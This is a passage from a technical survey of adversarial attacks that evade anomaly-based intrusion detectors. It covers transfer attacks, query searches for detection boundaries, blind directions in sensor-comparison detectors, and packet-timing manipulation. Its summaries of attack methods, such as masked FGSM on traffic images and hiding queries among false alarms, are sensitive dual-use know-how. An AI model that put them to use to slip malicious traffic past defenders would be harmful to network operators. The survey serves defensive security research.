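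The theory suggests why anomaly detectors might be harder to fool. It defines usefulness in terms of labels, and a detector trained only on normal data has none, so its training doesn't reward it for picking up faint differences between normal and harmful inputs. An autoencoder can still learn fragile features, because fine detail helps it reproduce normal images. Salehi and colleagues point out that the same detail can help it reproduce anomalies. If so, the detector's weakness would be that it misses some unaltered anomalies.

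Their training method tries to remove such features. For each normal image, it finds the small change that moves the code furthest, then trains the autoencoder to map the changed image to a nearby code and to reconstruct the original from it. On MNIST, this raised the average AUROC from 95.9% to 97.5%. The improvement fits their explanation, but it is small and does not show how much fragile features contribute to successful evasion.

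### A test in one-class models

Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, tested the theory on models meant to recognise drones in photographs and reject everything else. They used three image encoders small enough for portable devices (MobileNetV3-small, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet18). Each encoder was already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and stayed fixed while a small classifier on top of it learned to enclose the drone images.

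PGD needed much larger changes to the input than in earlier work on classifiers with many classes. The settings that Ilyas and colleagues had used were ineffective, and a limit of 4/255 per pixel value had only a mild effect. At a limit of 0.25, about 16 times as large, all three models did little better than guessing, though ResNet18 performed somewhat better than the other two. Lau and colleagues suggest that telling one class from everything else may be easier than telling many classes apart.

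Lau and colleagues then adapted the relabelling experiment. They gave each image a random label, "drone" or "not drone", and altered the image so that the original model's output matched the label. They trained new models on these images and tested them on other images altered in the same way. The models based on MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 were almost perfect at the two larger limits, 0.25 and 0.5, while those based on EfficientNetB0 did no better than chance. They conclude that one-class models learn fragile features, but that these features are not always useful for the task. Neither the size of an encoder nor its resistance to attack predicted whether the features would be useful.

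In the test on unaltered images, which is closer to the one Ilyas and colleagues used, all three new models performed at chance level with alterations of up to 0.5. The near-perfect results on altered images may therefore mean only that the attack left a consistent mark for the new models to recognise. EfficientNetB0 failed both tests at this setting, so its weakness looks more like bugs than a reliance on useful patterns.

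This experiment can't show whether training on normal data alone avoids fragile features. The models were trained with birds, eagles and airliners as known examples of what to reject, so they were part anomaly detector and part supervised classifier. Their encoders were also pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the fragile features may come from that pretraining.

### Blind spots in detectors that compare sensors

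*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that check whether several data sources agree. A separate model uses the same data to make a prediction, such as whether a machine needs repair. The attacker controls some of the sources and wants to change the prediction without raising an alarm. This goal differs from hiding an existing attack, but both depend on how the residual responds to changes in the input.

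Let $b$ be a list of small adjustments that the attacker can make, $K$ a matrix giving their effect on the residual, and $u$ their effect on the prediction. For an autoencoder whose features are all under the attacker's control, $K$ is $I - J$. When all parts of the residual have equal weight, the "visibility margin" is

$$\Gamma = \min_b \lVert Kb \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^\top b = 1$$

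$\Gamma$ is the smallest change in the residual that accompanies one unit of change in the prediction. If some adjustment changes the prediction but not the residual, $\Gamma$ is zero, and Chebolu and colleagues call the detector blind to first order. "First order" means that the calculation is exact only for very small changes.

In the linear example, adding the same amount to both features leaves the residual unchanged. If the prediction depends on the average of the two features, the attacker can therefore change it by any amount without changing the residual, and $\Gamma = 0$. If the prediction depends on their difference, each unit of change in the prediction raises or lowers the length of the residual by 0.71, so $\Gamma = 0.71$.

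Chebolu and colleagues used recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Five summary statistics per channel gave 85 features, and four models predicted the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The main detector measured how far each reading departed from normal in the eight directions in which the training data varied least. Its false-positive rate was 3.18%. The attacker could scale each channel it controlled and add a constant.

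The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But it was blind to first order on 64.7% of the tested combinations of prediction task and controlled channels, in which the attacker controlled one to four channels. A random corruption nearly always disturbs at least one relationship that the detector checks, but a deliberate attacker can coordinate several adjustments so that their effects on the residual cancel.

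The 64.7% figure depends heavily on how many directions the detector uses. The detector was blind on at least 98.9% of the combinations when it used four directions or fewer, and on none when it used all 85. With all 85, it measured distance from the average in every direction, so its normal region no longer had open ends. These percentages do not measure how using all 85 directions would affect the detection of ordinary faults.

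Even with the same two channels under attack, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the risk varied greatly from one prediction to another. The last column gives the change that an attack achieved, in standardised units:

| Prediction | Visibility margin | Change achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler | 1.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0008 |
| Pump | 2.31 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0185 |
| Valve | 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0794 |
| Accumulator | 3.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1301 |

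A comparison of attacks is more relevant to the gap between classifiers and anomaly detectors. When the attacker followed only the gradient of the prediction, as standard attacks on classifiers do, the detector raised an alarm in at least 94.8% of cases. When the attacker also took the detector into account, the alarm rate fell to a median of 49.2%. These attacks made the model overestimate the machine's health in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, depending on how the data were divided, compared with 5.1% to 7.3% for attacks that only tried to avoid the detector. The alarm rate under the standard attack was therefore high partly because the attack ignored the detector.

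An attack can still fail when the detector is blind to first order, because larger changes can raise an alarm. In a separate test, Chebolu and colleagues searched for attacks of limited size that would produce a falsely reassuring prediction without an alarm. They found such attacks in 94 of 680 cases (14%). Checking the cases with the smallest margins first found a median of four failures in ten checks, compared with none in random order. Ranking the cases by the gradient of the prediction alone did about as well.

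Two neural-network detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no exact blind directions. However, GDN's margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 and TranAD's from 0.010 to 3,112, so some changes to the prediction were far less visible than others. Smaller margins were associated with more undetected errors in all four divisions of the data, although the correlation varied from weak to fairly strong.

In tests on 60 pairs of channels from the hydraulic data, Chebolu and colleagues found that the attacks also worked when the attacker had only surrogate models. An attacker with full knowledge changed the prediction by a median of 0.155 standardised units. Surrogates of the same design as the real models, some trained on as little as 10% of the data, gave medians between 0.058 and 0.156, and a surrogate of a different design gave 0.089. The estimated effect on the real detector's residual remained tiny, at most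 about 0.00002. The attacks probably transfer because the blind directions come largely from relationships among the sensors, which any model trained on the same rig will tend to learn. However, these surrogates were trained on the rig's own data, which an outside attacker may not have.

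## Why attacks built on one model fail on another

Transfer attacks worked well in the sensor study by Chebolu and colleagues, where surrogates and targets were trained on data from the same machine. In the direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues name only supervised classifiers as surrogates, so some of the gap in attack success may come from building the attack on the wrong kind of model.

### How a transfer attack works

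*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) reports that in earlier studies, around 30% to 70% of the inputs altered to fool a surrogate model also fooled the target.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimate the effect on the target from the gradients of the two models. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss and $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's. An attacker who may make a change of length $\varepsilon$ follows the surrogate's gradient:

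$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla \hat\ell(x)}{\lVert \nabla \hat\ell(x) \rVert}$$

If the change is small, the target's loss rises by about

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x) = \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target would have $\cos\theta = 1$. With $\cos\theta = 0.3$, the transfer attack achieves 30% of that rise, and with a negative value it makes the target's answer more accurate. The length of the target's gradient, $\lVert \nabla \ell(x) \rVert$, limits both kinds of attack.

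Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variance of the surrogate's loss at the same input across surrogates trained on different samples. When this variance is high, the surrogate's gradient partly reflects chance features of its own training, which the target does not share. Simpler surrogates tend to vary less, and attacks built on them tended to transfer better.

For an anomaly detector, the attacker needs the score to fall from $s(x)$ to the threshold $t$. To first order, the transfer attack succeeds if

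$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla s(x) \rVert \cos\theta \ge s(x) - t$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between the attacker's step and the direction that lowers the score fastest.

Katzir and Elovici argue that whether an attack transfers depends only on the positions of the surrogate's and target's decision boundaries. An altered input fools a model if it lies on the opposite side of that model's boundary from the original. The attacker constructs the input to cross the surrogate's boundary, but it may not cross the target's. The proof does little more than restate the definition of transfer, though it makes clear that fooling the surrogate doesn't guarantee fooling the target. It is compatible with the gradient account, which estimates how far a step goes towards the target's boundary.

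Their experiments show how much two boundaries can differ. They trained one convolutional network on the MNIST digits as a surrogate and 100 more as targets, changing only the random starting weights. Using HopSkipJump with full access to the surrogate, they made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 digits. On average, an altered digit fooled 8% of the targets. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure was 36%. HopSkipJump produces images very close to the surrogate's boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to undo the attack. This probably lowered both figures.

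Katzir and Elovici also repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with a second surrogate that differed from the first only in its starting weights. They excluded alterations that fooled no target with either surrogate, and the two surrogates gave the same result for only 27% of the rest. Attacks can therefore transfer poorly even when the models are of the same kind and none is an anomaly detector.

When the targets were random forests, however, the altered digits fooled 74% of them, even though the surrogate was still a convolutional network. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse in network traffic, where JSMA never fooled the random forest. The forests in the digit experiment may have been fragile to small changes in many pixels. Similarity between the surrogate and the target does not reliably predict transfer.

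### Why a classifier can give the wrong direction

A simple model shows how a step away from the harmful class can fail to reach the normal region. Suppose that normal data centre on $m$ and known attacks centre on another point, with the same independent spread in every feature. The best classifier then has a flat boundary. Its gradient always points along $u$, the direction from the centre of the normal data to the centre of the attacks. Take the squared distance from $m$ as the anomaly score, and split a harmful input into two parts:

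$$x = m + a\,u + r$$

The number $a$ measures how far the input lies from normal in the direction of the known attacks, and $r$ contains every other departure from normal, at right angles to $u$. A transfer attack of size $\varepsilon$ changes only the first part, so the new score is

$$s(x - \varepsilon u) = (a-\varepsilon)^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2$$

The score cannot fall below $\lVert r \rVert^2$. If $\lVert r \rVert^2$ exceeds the threshold, the transfer attack fails at every step size, as with the input at (6, 4) in the earlier two-feature example. The two gradients at that input point in fairly similar directions ($\cos\theta = 0.83$), and the first-order formula predicts success after a step of about 5, but the detector still flags the result. Good alignment at the original input is therefore not enough when the attack has to move the input a long way.

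Step size also matters when $r = 0$. In the earlier example with one feature, the harmful input is at 10, the classifier's boundary is at 5 and the detector accepts values from −3 to 3. Any step of more than 5 fools the classifier, but only steps between 7 and 13 fool the detector, because shorter steps leave the input above 3 and longer ones take it below −3.

A common way of improving transfer is to move altered inputs further past the surrogate's boundary. In *Unscrambling the Rectification of Adversarial Attacks Transferability across Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Ghelichkhani and colleagues (2023) note that standard attack software keeps distortion low and so leaves the inputs close to that boundary. They push the inputs further, within a distortion limit, so that a small difference between the models is less likely to undo the attack. The extra distance usually helps against another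 classifier, but it helps against an anomaly detector only while the input is still moving towards the normal data.

Real classifiers have curved boundaries, and their gradients change from point to point. Even so, an attacker who follows those gradients may leave an input's other abnormal properties unchanged or make them worse.

### Transfer between generative and discriminative classifiers

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) tested a similar difference in training by comparing generative and discriminative image classifiers. A discriminative classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative classifier models what inputs of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. Like an anomaly detector, it measures how well an input fits a set of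 examples, but it learns from labelled classes.

Li and colleagues built seven classifiers from variational autoencoders, which are autoencoders that also model the probability of the data. They attacked each one on MNIST using PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, then tested the successful attacks on the others. The table gives results for four of the seven sources. Each figure is the share of transferred images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the other classifiers of that kind.

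| Model used to build the attack | Generative targets | Discriminative targets |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ (generative) | 77% | 47% |
| GBZ (generative) | 38% | 20% |
| DFX (discriminative) | 37% | 86% |
| DBX (discriminative) | 7% | 5% |

Attacks built on GFZ and DFX transferred much better to classifiers of the same kind. But attacks built on DBX transferred to almost no other classifiers, even discriminative ones, so differences among classifiers of the same kind can matter as much as differences between kinds.

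The study also included a check that works more like an anomaly detector, rejecting an image if the generative model assigns a low probability to the image together with its predicted label. Li and colleagues set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. In the four generative classifiers, the check flagged at least 99.6% of the images built on DFX and 89% to 98% of those built on other generative classifiers, so most of the altered images were unusual whichever model they were built on. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the distortion is easy to see. On a second task, telling aeroplanes from frogs in small photographs, the check caught far fewer altered images.

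Li and colleagues also trained ordinary convolutional networks as surrogates to imitate the generative classifiers. A direct PGD attack reduced GFZ's accuracy on MNIST to 7.7%. Accuracy was 51.1% when the attacker built the same attack on a surrogate trained to match GFZ's output probabilities, and 61.9% when the surrogate was trained only on GFZ's labels. These attacks fooled the surrogates themselves almost every time. A surrogate can therefore copy a target's outputs fairly well without copying the gradients that an attacker needs. GFZ's low accuracy under direct attack also shows that a classifier can resist transferred attacks without being robust.

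### Which data the detector compares with

Whether a transferred input looks abnormal depends on what the detector compares it with. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, make this point about data in tables, such as medical records. An altered record may still resemble its original class, and so look ordinary in the data as a whole. It may look abnormal only when compared with the class the classifier now assigns it to.

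They therefore train a separate detector for each class and check each altered record with the detector for its predicted class. One version is an autoencoder with a threshold two standard deviations above the mean reconstruction error on unaltered validation data. They use it to assess two query attacks and five transfer attacks on tree classifiers. The transfer attacks follow a neural network's gradient.

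In intrusion detection, an altered attack that evades a classifier is always labeled "normal". An anomaly detector trained only on normal traffic therefore makes the class-specific comparison that Itzhakev and colleagues recommend. A detector trained on a mixture of normal traffic and attacks doesn't make this comparison, so it could accept an altered attack because it still resembles an ordinary attack.

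Some detectors will also catch more transfer attacks than others. Itzhakev and colleagues expect isolation forests to detect records far from the rest of the data but to be less sensitive to subtle inconsistencies between features. An isolation forest might therefore miss a transfer attack that an autoencoder catches.

### Transfer among supervised intrusion detectors

Alatawi's *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (September 2026) provides a useful baseline because it measures transfer without anomaly detectors. Alatawi trained 15 supervised models on records of network connections, built eight attacks on one of them, a feed-forward neural network, and tested the altered records on all 15. She altered the computed features, not the packets.

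The attacks that transferred best were PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, which searches for the shortest path across a classifier's boundary. Their median success rates were between 82% and 88%. HopSkipJump averaged 53% and one version of C&W 47%, while JSMA and another version of C&W did worse.

The study reports each model's detection rate on unaltered attacks, and on a test set that mixes 230,879 unaltered attacks with 205,224 altered ones. These figures allow an estimate of how many altered attacks each model missed, averaged over the eight methods:

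| Model | Unaltered attacks missed | Altered attacks missed (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network (the surrogate) | 8% | 82% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 3% | 80% |
| Random forest | 3% | 71% |
| XGBoost | 3% | 52% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 9% | 32% |
| LightGBM | 2% | 25% |

Rounding in the published figures could shift each estimate by nearly two percentage points. The same calculation gives an average of about 56% for all 15 models. That agrees with the average in the study's evaluation of defences, but not with the 41% in its abstract.

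Transfer varied widely even though every model had learned from the same labelled data. The multilayer perceptron was a neural network, like the surrogate, but it missed less than half as many altered attacks as the random forest. LightGBM missed only 25% of transferred attacks, so a low transfer rate alone is weak evidence that an anomaly detector resists these attacks because it was trained on normal data.

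*Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, by Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, also uses the name "anomaly detection systems" for classifiers trained on labelled data. It tested transfer to six of them. On records from electric-vehicle charging stations, PGD attacks built on a neural network lowered the random forest's detection rate from 91% to 68% and the multilayer perceptron's from 93% to 79%. The attacks used $\varepsilon = 0.31$, which is a large change for features that run from 0 to 1, but both models still detected most of the altered records.

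### Surrogates trained on normal data

An attacker who expects an anomaly detector can train one as the surrogate. *PANDA* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) does this with an image autoencoder, after converting network packets into an image that can be converted back. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

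PANDA writes each packet as 235 bits, which encode the time since the previous packet, the addresses, the port numbers and the packet's length. It stacks 235 packets to form a square black-and-white image, with one row per packet. The attacker trains a convolutional autoencoder on images of normal traffic and sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of their reconstruction errors. The attack then uses FGSM to lower the error of a malicious image:

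$$x' = \Pi_{[0,1]}\big(x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x)) \odot M\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the 32 columns that hold timing bits and 0 elsewhere, so the attack does not change addresses, ports or packet lengths. $\Pi_{[0,1]}$ keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Bunzel and Siwakoti print the formula with a plus sign before $\varepsilon$, which would raise the reconstruction error if taken literally. The attacker then decodes the altered image into packets and sends them to the target.

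According to Bunzel and Siwakoti, PANDA reliably evaded its own autoencoder on traffic from household devices and transferred to other intrusion detectors. They give no success rates for individual targets, so their account does not show how much an autoencoder surrogate narrows the gap. Saving the altered traffic as packets also removes much of the attack's effect.

An attack that uses an autoencoder as its surrogate won't necessarily transfer to every other autoencoder. Bunzel and Siwakoti trained a small autoencoder on only the timing bits of unaltered traffic. It flagged 98.6% of the altered sequences and fewer than 0.1% of the unaltered ones. Although they designed it with PANDA in mind and the attacker didn't know about it, two autoencoders trained on different parts of the same packets can still respond very differently to the same alteration.

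The 2024 study *Toward Transferable Adversarial Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* examined transfer between autoencoders. Attacks that took many steps did better than single-step attacks. Methods that improve transfer between image classifiers helped little, which the study attributes to the small number of traffic features that an attacker can change. Removing the surrogate's nonlinear activation functions did help significantly.

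The gradient account suggests a reason. If a linear autoencoder reconstructs $x$ as $Px$, where $P$ is a fixed matrix, its score has the gradient

$$\nabla s(x) = 2\,(I-P)^\top (I-P)\,x$$

A linear surrogate's gradient varies smoothly with the input and depends on broad correlations in the training data. A nonlinear autoencoder's gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs, and those changes may be specific to one trained model. The linear surrogate should therefore vary less between training runs, and Demontis and colleagues associate lower variability with better transfer.

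A surrogate copied from the target itself may work even better. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection in IoT Systems*, Qiu, Dong and Zhang (2020) had only black-box access to Kitsune, which they used to train a copy and build their attack on it. They report an average success rate of 94.31%. ETA, the most successful attack on KitNET in the direct comparison, reached 69.66%. The experiments used different traffic and alterations, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, 94.31% is close to C&W's success rates against neural classifiers, which suggests that a suitable surrogate can close most of the gap between this detector and those classifiers.

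### Searching with queries

An attacker can also skip the surrogate and query the detector directly. If the attacker has one input that the detector accepts, a binary search between that input and the harmful one finds the boundary quickly. In the one-feature example, with a normal input at 0 and a harmful one at 10, the attacker tries 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125 and about 2.8. The detector accepts only 2.5 and 2.8, so after five queries the attacker knows that the boundary is between about 2.8 and 3.1. With many features, the same search finds a point on the boundary, but not necessarily the one closest to the harmful input.

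In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) proved that an attacker can often evade a classifier with close to the smallest alteration that would work. The result applies when either the accepted region or the flagged region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the size of an alteration is measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the features, the number of queries the attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features.

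The method is easiest to follow when the flagged region is convex. The attacker picks an amount $C$ and tries raising and lowering each feature by $C$, one at a time. If the model flags all of these inputs, it must also flag every alteration with a total change of $C$ or less, because each of those is a weighted average of these flagged inputs. If the model accepts one, the attacker has an evasion with a total change of $C$. Either result narrows the range in which the smallest successful change can lie. With 100 features, each round takes up to 200 queries. If the top of that range starts out at 100 times the bottom, six rounds are enough to get within 10% of the minimum, using at most 1,200 queries.

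For an anomaly detector, the more relevant case is often a convex accepted region. A spherical normal region is convex, and so is the endless strip that a linear autoencoder accepts. Nelson and colleagues' method for this case needs an accepted input to start from. It samples other accepted inputs at random and gradually discards parts of the region that are too far from the harmful input. This takes many more queries, but the number is still polynomial. Enclosing the normal data tightly may thus make evasion take more queries without preventing a persistent attacker from finding the smallest change that gets the harmful input accepted.

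The theorem does not cover a normal region made up of separate clusters, and a deep detector such as KitNET may not have a convex one. *Black Box Attacks on Deep Anomaly Detectors* (Kuppa, Grzonkowski and colleagues, 2019) presents a practical attack on such detectors that uses a limited number of queries. The attacker first collects samples and estimates the lower-dimensional surface near which the data lie. This reduces the number of queries needed to learn how the detector's thresholds divide the data. The attacker then generates candidates within spherical regions of the input space. Kuppa and colleagues report that the attack succeeded against several deep anomaly detectors, so hiding the model did not protect them.

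An attacker who can only query a model still does worse than one who knows it fully. Li and colleagues tested an attack that estimates gradients from a classifier's numerical outputs. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it reduced the accuracy of the four generative classifiers to 56% to 79%, while PGD with the true gradients reduced it to 2% to 30%.

### The cost of alarms

In a laboratory, an attacker can use flagged queries to locate the boundary without risking detection, but on a live network those queries can also alert the operator. Three of the five queries in the binary search above would set off an alarm. HopSkipJump searches along the boundary, so many of its queries are likely to be flagged.

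The risk of being noticed grows quickly with the number of queries. If half of 1,200 queries raise an alarm, and each alarm has an independent 1% chance of prompting an investigation, the attacker has about a 0.2% chance of finishing unnoticed ($0.99^{600}$). An attack that needs only eight queries, four of them flagged, has a 96% chance. Query limits therefore matter more against a live detector than a polynomial bound might suggest.

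The attacker also needs to see the detector's output. Many intrusion detectors send alarms only to the operator, so the attacker cannot tell whether a query succeeded unless the system visibly reacts, for example by blocking traffic. NetMasquerade, described earlier, relied on feedback about whether its trial traffic got through. Kitsune also scores packets using running statistics, so the same packet may receive different scores at different times.

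False alarms can hide an attacker's search. At the earlier estimate of three false alarms a second for one surveillance camera, a detector would produce 600 in about three minutes. An operator would have trouble spotting 600 more alarms from the search, unless they all came from one unfamiliar address. A lower false-positive rate makes each flagged query easier to notice.

How much a failed attempt matters depends on the attacker. Katzir and Elovici describe someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even a 20% chance of detection is unacceptable. They conclude that such attackers can't rely on transfer, because they can't predict whether a particular altered input will work. Someone who controls thousands of infected devices can tolerate losing most of them, and may be satisfied with a success rate that looks low in published results.

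## Limits on what an attacker can change

An attacker may know which change would lower an anomaly score but be unable to make it. In network intrusion detection, the attacker controls packets, while the detector scores numbers it computes from those packets. Some of the resistance credited to anomaly detectors may therefore come from the difficulty of altering network traffic, which also hinders attacks on supervised classifiers.

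### Pixels and packets

An attacker can set each pixel in a digital image to any value in the permitted range, and the result is still an image. Changing network traffic features this freely usually produces values that no real traffic could have.

An attacker's packets have to follow the protocol, or the receiving machine may discard them. They also have to carry out the attack. A flood slowed to one packet a minute might look normal, but it would no longer overwhelm its target. In a two-way connection, the victim may send about half the packets, and the attacker can influence those only indirectly, for example by delaying the request that prompts a reply.

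Features also depend on one another. If a connection has $n$ packets and lasts $d$ seconds, the mean gap between packets is

$$\bar g = \frac{d}{n-1}$$

An attacker can choose only two of a connection's packet count, duration and mean gap between packets, because those two determine the third. For example, eleven packets over 5 seconds have a mean gap of 0.5 seconds. Suppose a gradient attack raises the packet count by 10% and lowers the duration and mean gap by 10% each. The result is 12.1 packets over 4.5 seconds with a mean gap of 0.45 seconds. No real connection can have these values, since packets come in whole numbers and twelve packets over 4.5 seconds have a mean gap of 0.41 seconds. Adding a packet also changes the total number of bytes and usually the average packet size.

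Let $F$ be the set of feature lists that the attacker can produce with a working attack. The smallest change that evades the detector is then

$$c_t^F(x) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+\delta) \le t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in F$$

The attacker's cost under a restriction can never be smaller than $c_t(x)$, the cost without it. Restrictions raise the cost of evading a supervised classifier in the same way, so they explain a difference in attack success only if they obstruct attacks on anomaly detectors more.

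In the earlier example with two features, suppose the attacker cannot change the second feature of the harmful input at (6, 4). The attacker can still evade the classifier by changing the first feature by 3, because the classifier ignores the second. But no value of the first feature puts the input inside the detector's circle, so the restriction protects only the detector.

However, the attacks in the direct comparison of ten detectors altered the computed features and did not have to produce traffic, so the difficulty of building packets cannot explain their low success rates.

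### What happens when altered traffic becomes packets

Bunzel and Siwakoti measured how converting altered features into packets affects an attack. They used PANDA, which changes the timing bits in an image of network traffic. Before the conversion, the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the altered image was clearly different from its error on the original malicious traffic. After they saved the altered traffic as packets and read it back, the error returned nearly to its original value.

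The packet file format limits the timings an attacker can use. It stores timings in whole microseconds, so a gap of 1,500.4 microseconds becomes 1,500. Timestamps also have to increase, which rules out some of the gaps the attack produces. The attack's step size, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, probably contributed to the problem as well. A timing bit starts at 0 or 1, so the altered image can contain values of 0.5, which no packet can carry.

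The altered images may not have evaded the autoencoder. Bunzel and Siwakoti call $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the best setting for evasion, but they report that the reconstruction error peaked there, and evasion requires a low error.

They also built two additional detectors to catch altered traffic. One is the small autoencoder described earlier, which examines only timing bits. The other measures how much of the main autoencoder's error falls in the 32 timing columns of the 235-column image:

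$$S = \frac{E_{\text{timing}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

If errors were spread evenly over the image, $S$ would be 32/235, or 0.136. The detector flags an image if $S$ is at least 0.160. On traffic from cameras, $S$ averaged about 0.04 before alteration and 0.32 after.

This second detector flagged 38,947 of 39,058 altered images and only two of 39,058 unaltered ones. But on a smart light bulb, it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service-detection traffic. The detector missed just 111 altered images in total, so the bulb can have supplied only a small share of the images.

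Neither result measures protection against an attack that works on a real network. The second detector's test used images in memory that were never turned into packets. The timing autoencoder's test used saved packets, but saving them had already undone most of the attack's effect on the main autoencoder's error, so the main autoencoder might have flagged much of the traffic anyway. The attacker also did not know about either detector. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who optimised against the detectors, or altered fields other than timing, might evade them.

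### Low success against supervised classifiers

If limits on how an attacker can change traffic lower attack success, they should do so even when no anomaly detector is involved. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2020) provide a useful control in *Tiki-Taka*, where they attacked three neural networks under what they call realistic constraints. No attack succeeded more than 35.7% of the time.

All three networks were supervised classifiers, although the paper calls them "deep anomaly detectors". The longer journal version, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, describes training them on labelled flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with 14 types of attack. Training minimised cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a classifier's predictions are from the labels. The researchers duplicated malicious flows until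 there were as many as benign ones. The networks detected about 95% of malicious flows.

The attacker could change 22 of the 65 features, each by no more than 20%. An altered flow also had to pass some consistency checks. For example, the mean gap plus or minus one standard deviation had to stay between the smallest and largest gaps. All five attacks were query attacks that used only the decision on each trial flow. The table gives their success rates on 50,000 malicious flows, in per cent:

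| Attack | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Convolutional network with recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 35.7 | 21.9 | 35.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 35.7 | 20.1 | 35.7 |
| Boundary | 35.6 | 20.1 | 35.0 |
| Opt-Attack | 34.1 | 20.7 | 23.6 |
| NES | 27.7 | 16.1 | 6.3 |

If these rates had come from an anomaly detector, researchers might well have attributed them to its training on normal data. The averages also combine very different results for different types of traffic. Against the multilayer perceptron, Pointwise succeeded with 99% of flows from one slow denial-of-service attack and with none from Hulk, another denial-of-service attack.

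Some of the attacks' success may not be due to the alterations. Infiltration flows made up about 10% of the sample and accounted for nearly 6 percentage points of Pointwise's 35.7% success rate against the perceptron. Before any attack, 15-class versions of the same networks already labelled at least 91% of infiltration flows as normal.

The restrictions were also looser than they sound. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras describe the 22 features as time-based, but six of them concern bytes and packets, and others describe the timing of the victim's packets. The features that changed most were among those six. In the tests summarised above, successful attacks changed the number of forward packets per subflow by an average of 11.5%, and the gaps between packets by about 2%. The attacks never built any packets, and the listed checks do not require the altered features to agree with unaltered ones,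 such as packets per second, so some of the successful flows may be impossible to send.

When the attacker knew the networks and could change more features, the average success rate of the best attack rose to 91.4%, even with the 20% limit on each change still in place. Both conditions changed at once, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the increase.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a newer attack that alters only the timing of packets. It was tested on three supervised classifiers (a random forest, XGBoost and a multilayer perceptron) using traffic from industrial devices. Such systems often divide traffic into fixed time windows and compute features for each one. With one-second windows, delaying a packet from 0.98 to 1.01 seconds moves it into the next window and changes the statistics of both windows. The attack makes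 the smallest shift that moves a packet across a boundary, provided the shift is within the flow's usual variation in timing.

The attack reduced detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute but hardly affected other traffic. A query attack succeeded more often but needed many queries per window, while this one needed none. As in the Tiki-Taka study, some malicious traffic was hard to disguise from a supervised classifier because of limits on what the attacker could change.

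### Searching for packets that match

Hashemi and colleagues' packet attack on Kitsune, described earlier, tested each change on an exact copy of the detector. The attack in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) doesn't need a copy. The attacker has no access to the model or its outputs but, in the main version, knows which features the model uses. The attack first generates features that would look normal, then searches for packets that come close to producing them.

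A generative adversarial network handles the first step. Its generator $G$ takes the features $f$ of some malicious traffic, along with random noise $z$, and outputs a new list. Its discriminator $D$ learns to tell these lists from the features of normal traffic and outputs the probability that a list came from the generator. The generator learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(G(f,z)) + L(f, G(f,z))\big]$$

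where $L$ is the root-mean-square difference between the old features and the new ones. The first term pushes the new list towards normal traffic, and the second keeps it near the original. The attack therefore aims for the near edge of the normal region instead of its centre. In most tests this raised evasion by 10% to 20% compared with aiming at ordinary normal features, and on fuzzing traffic by more than 90%.

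In the second step, the attacker can change the timing of the original packets but cannot delete or reorder them. The attacker can also insert packets that the victim will ignore, as in the attack by Hashemi and colleagues. The larger of two budgets allowed up to one extra packet for every two original ones, and the traffic could last up to five times as long.

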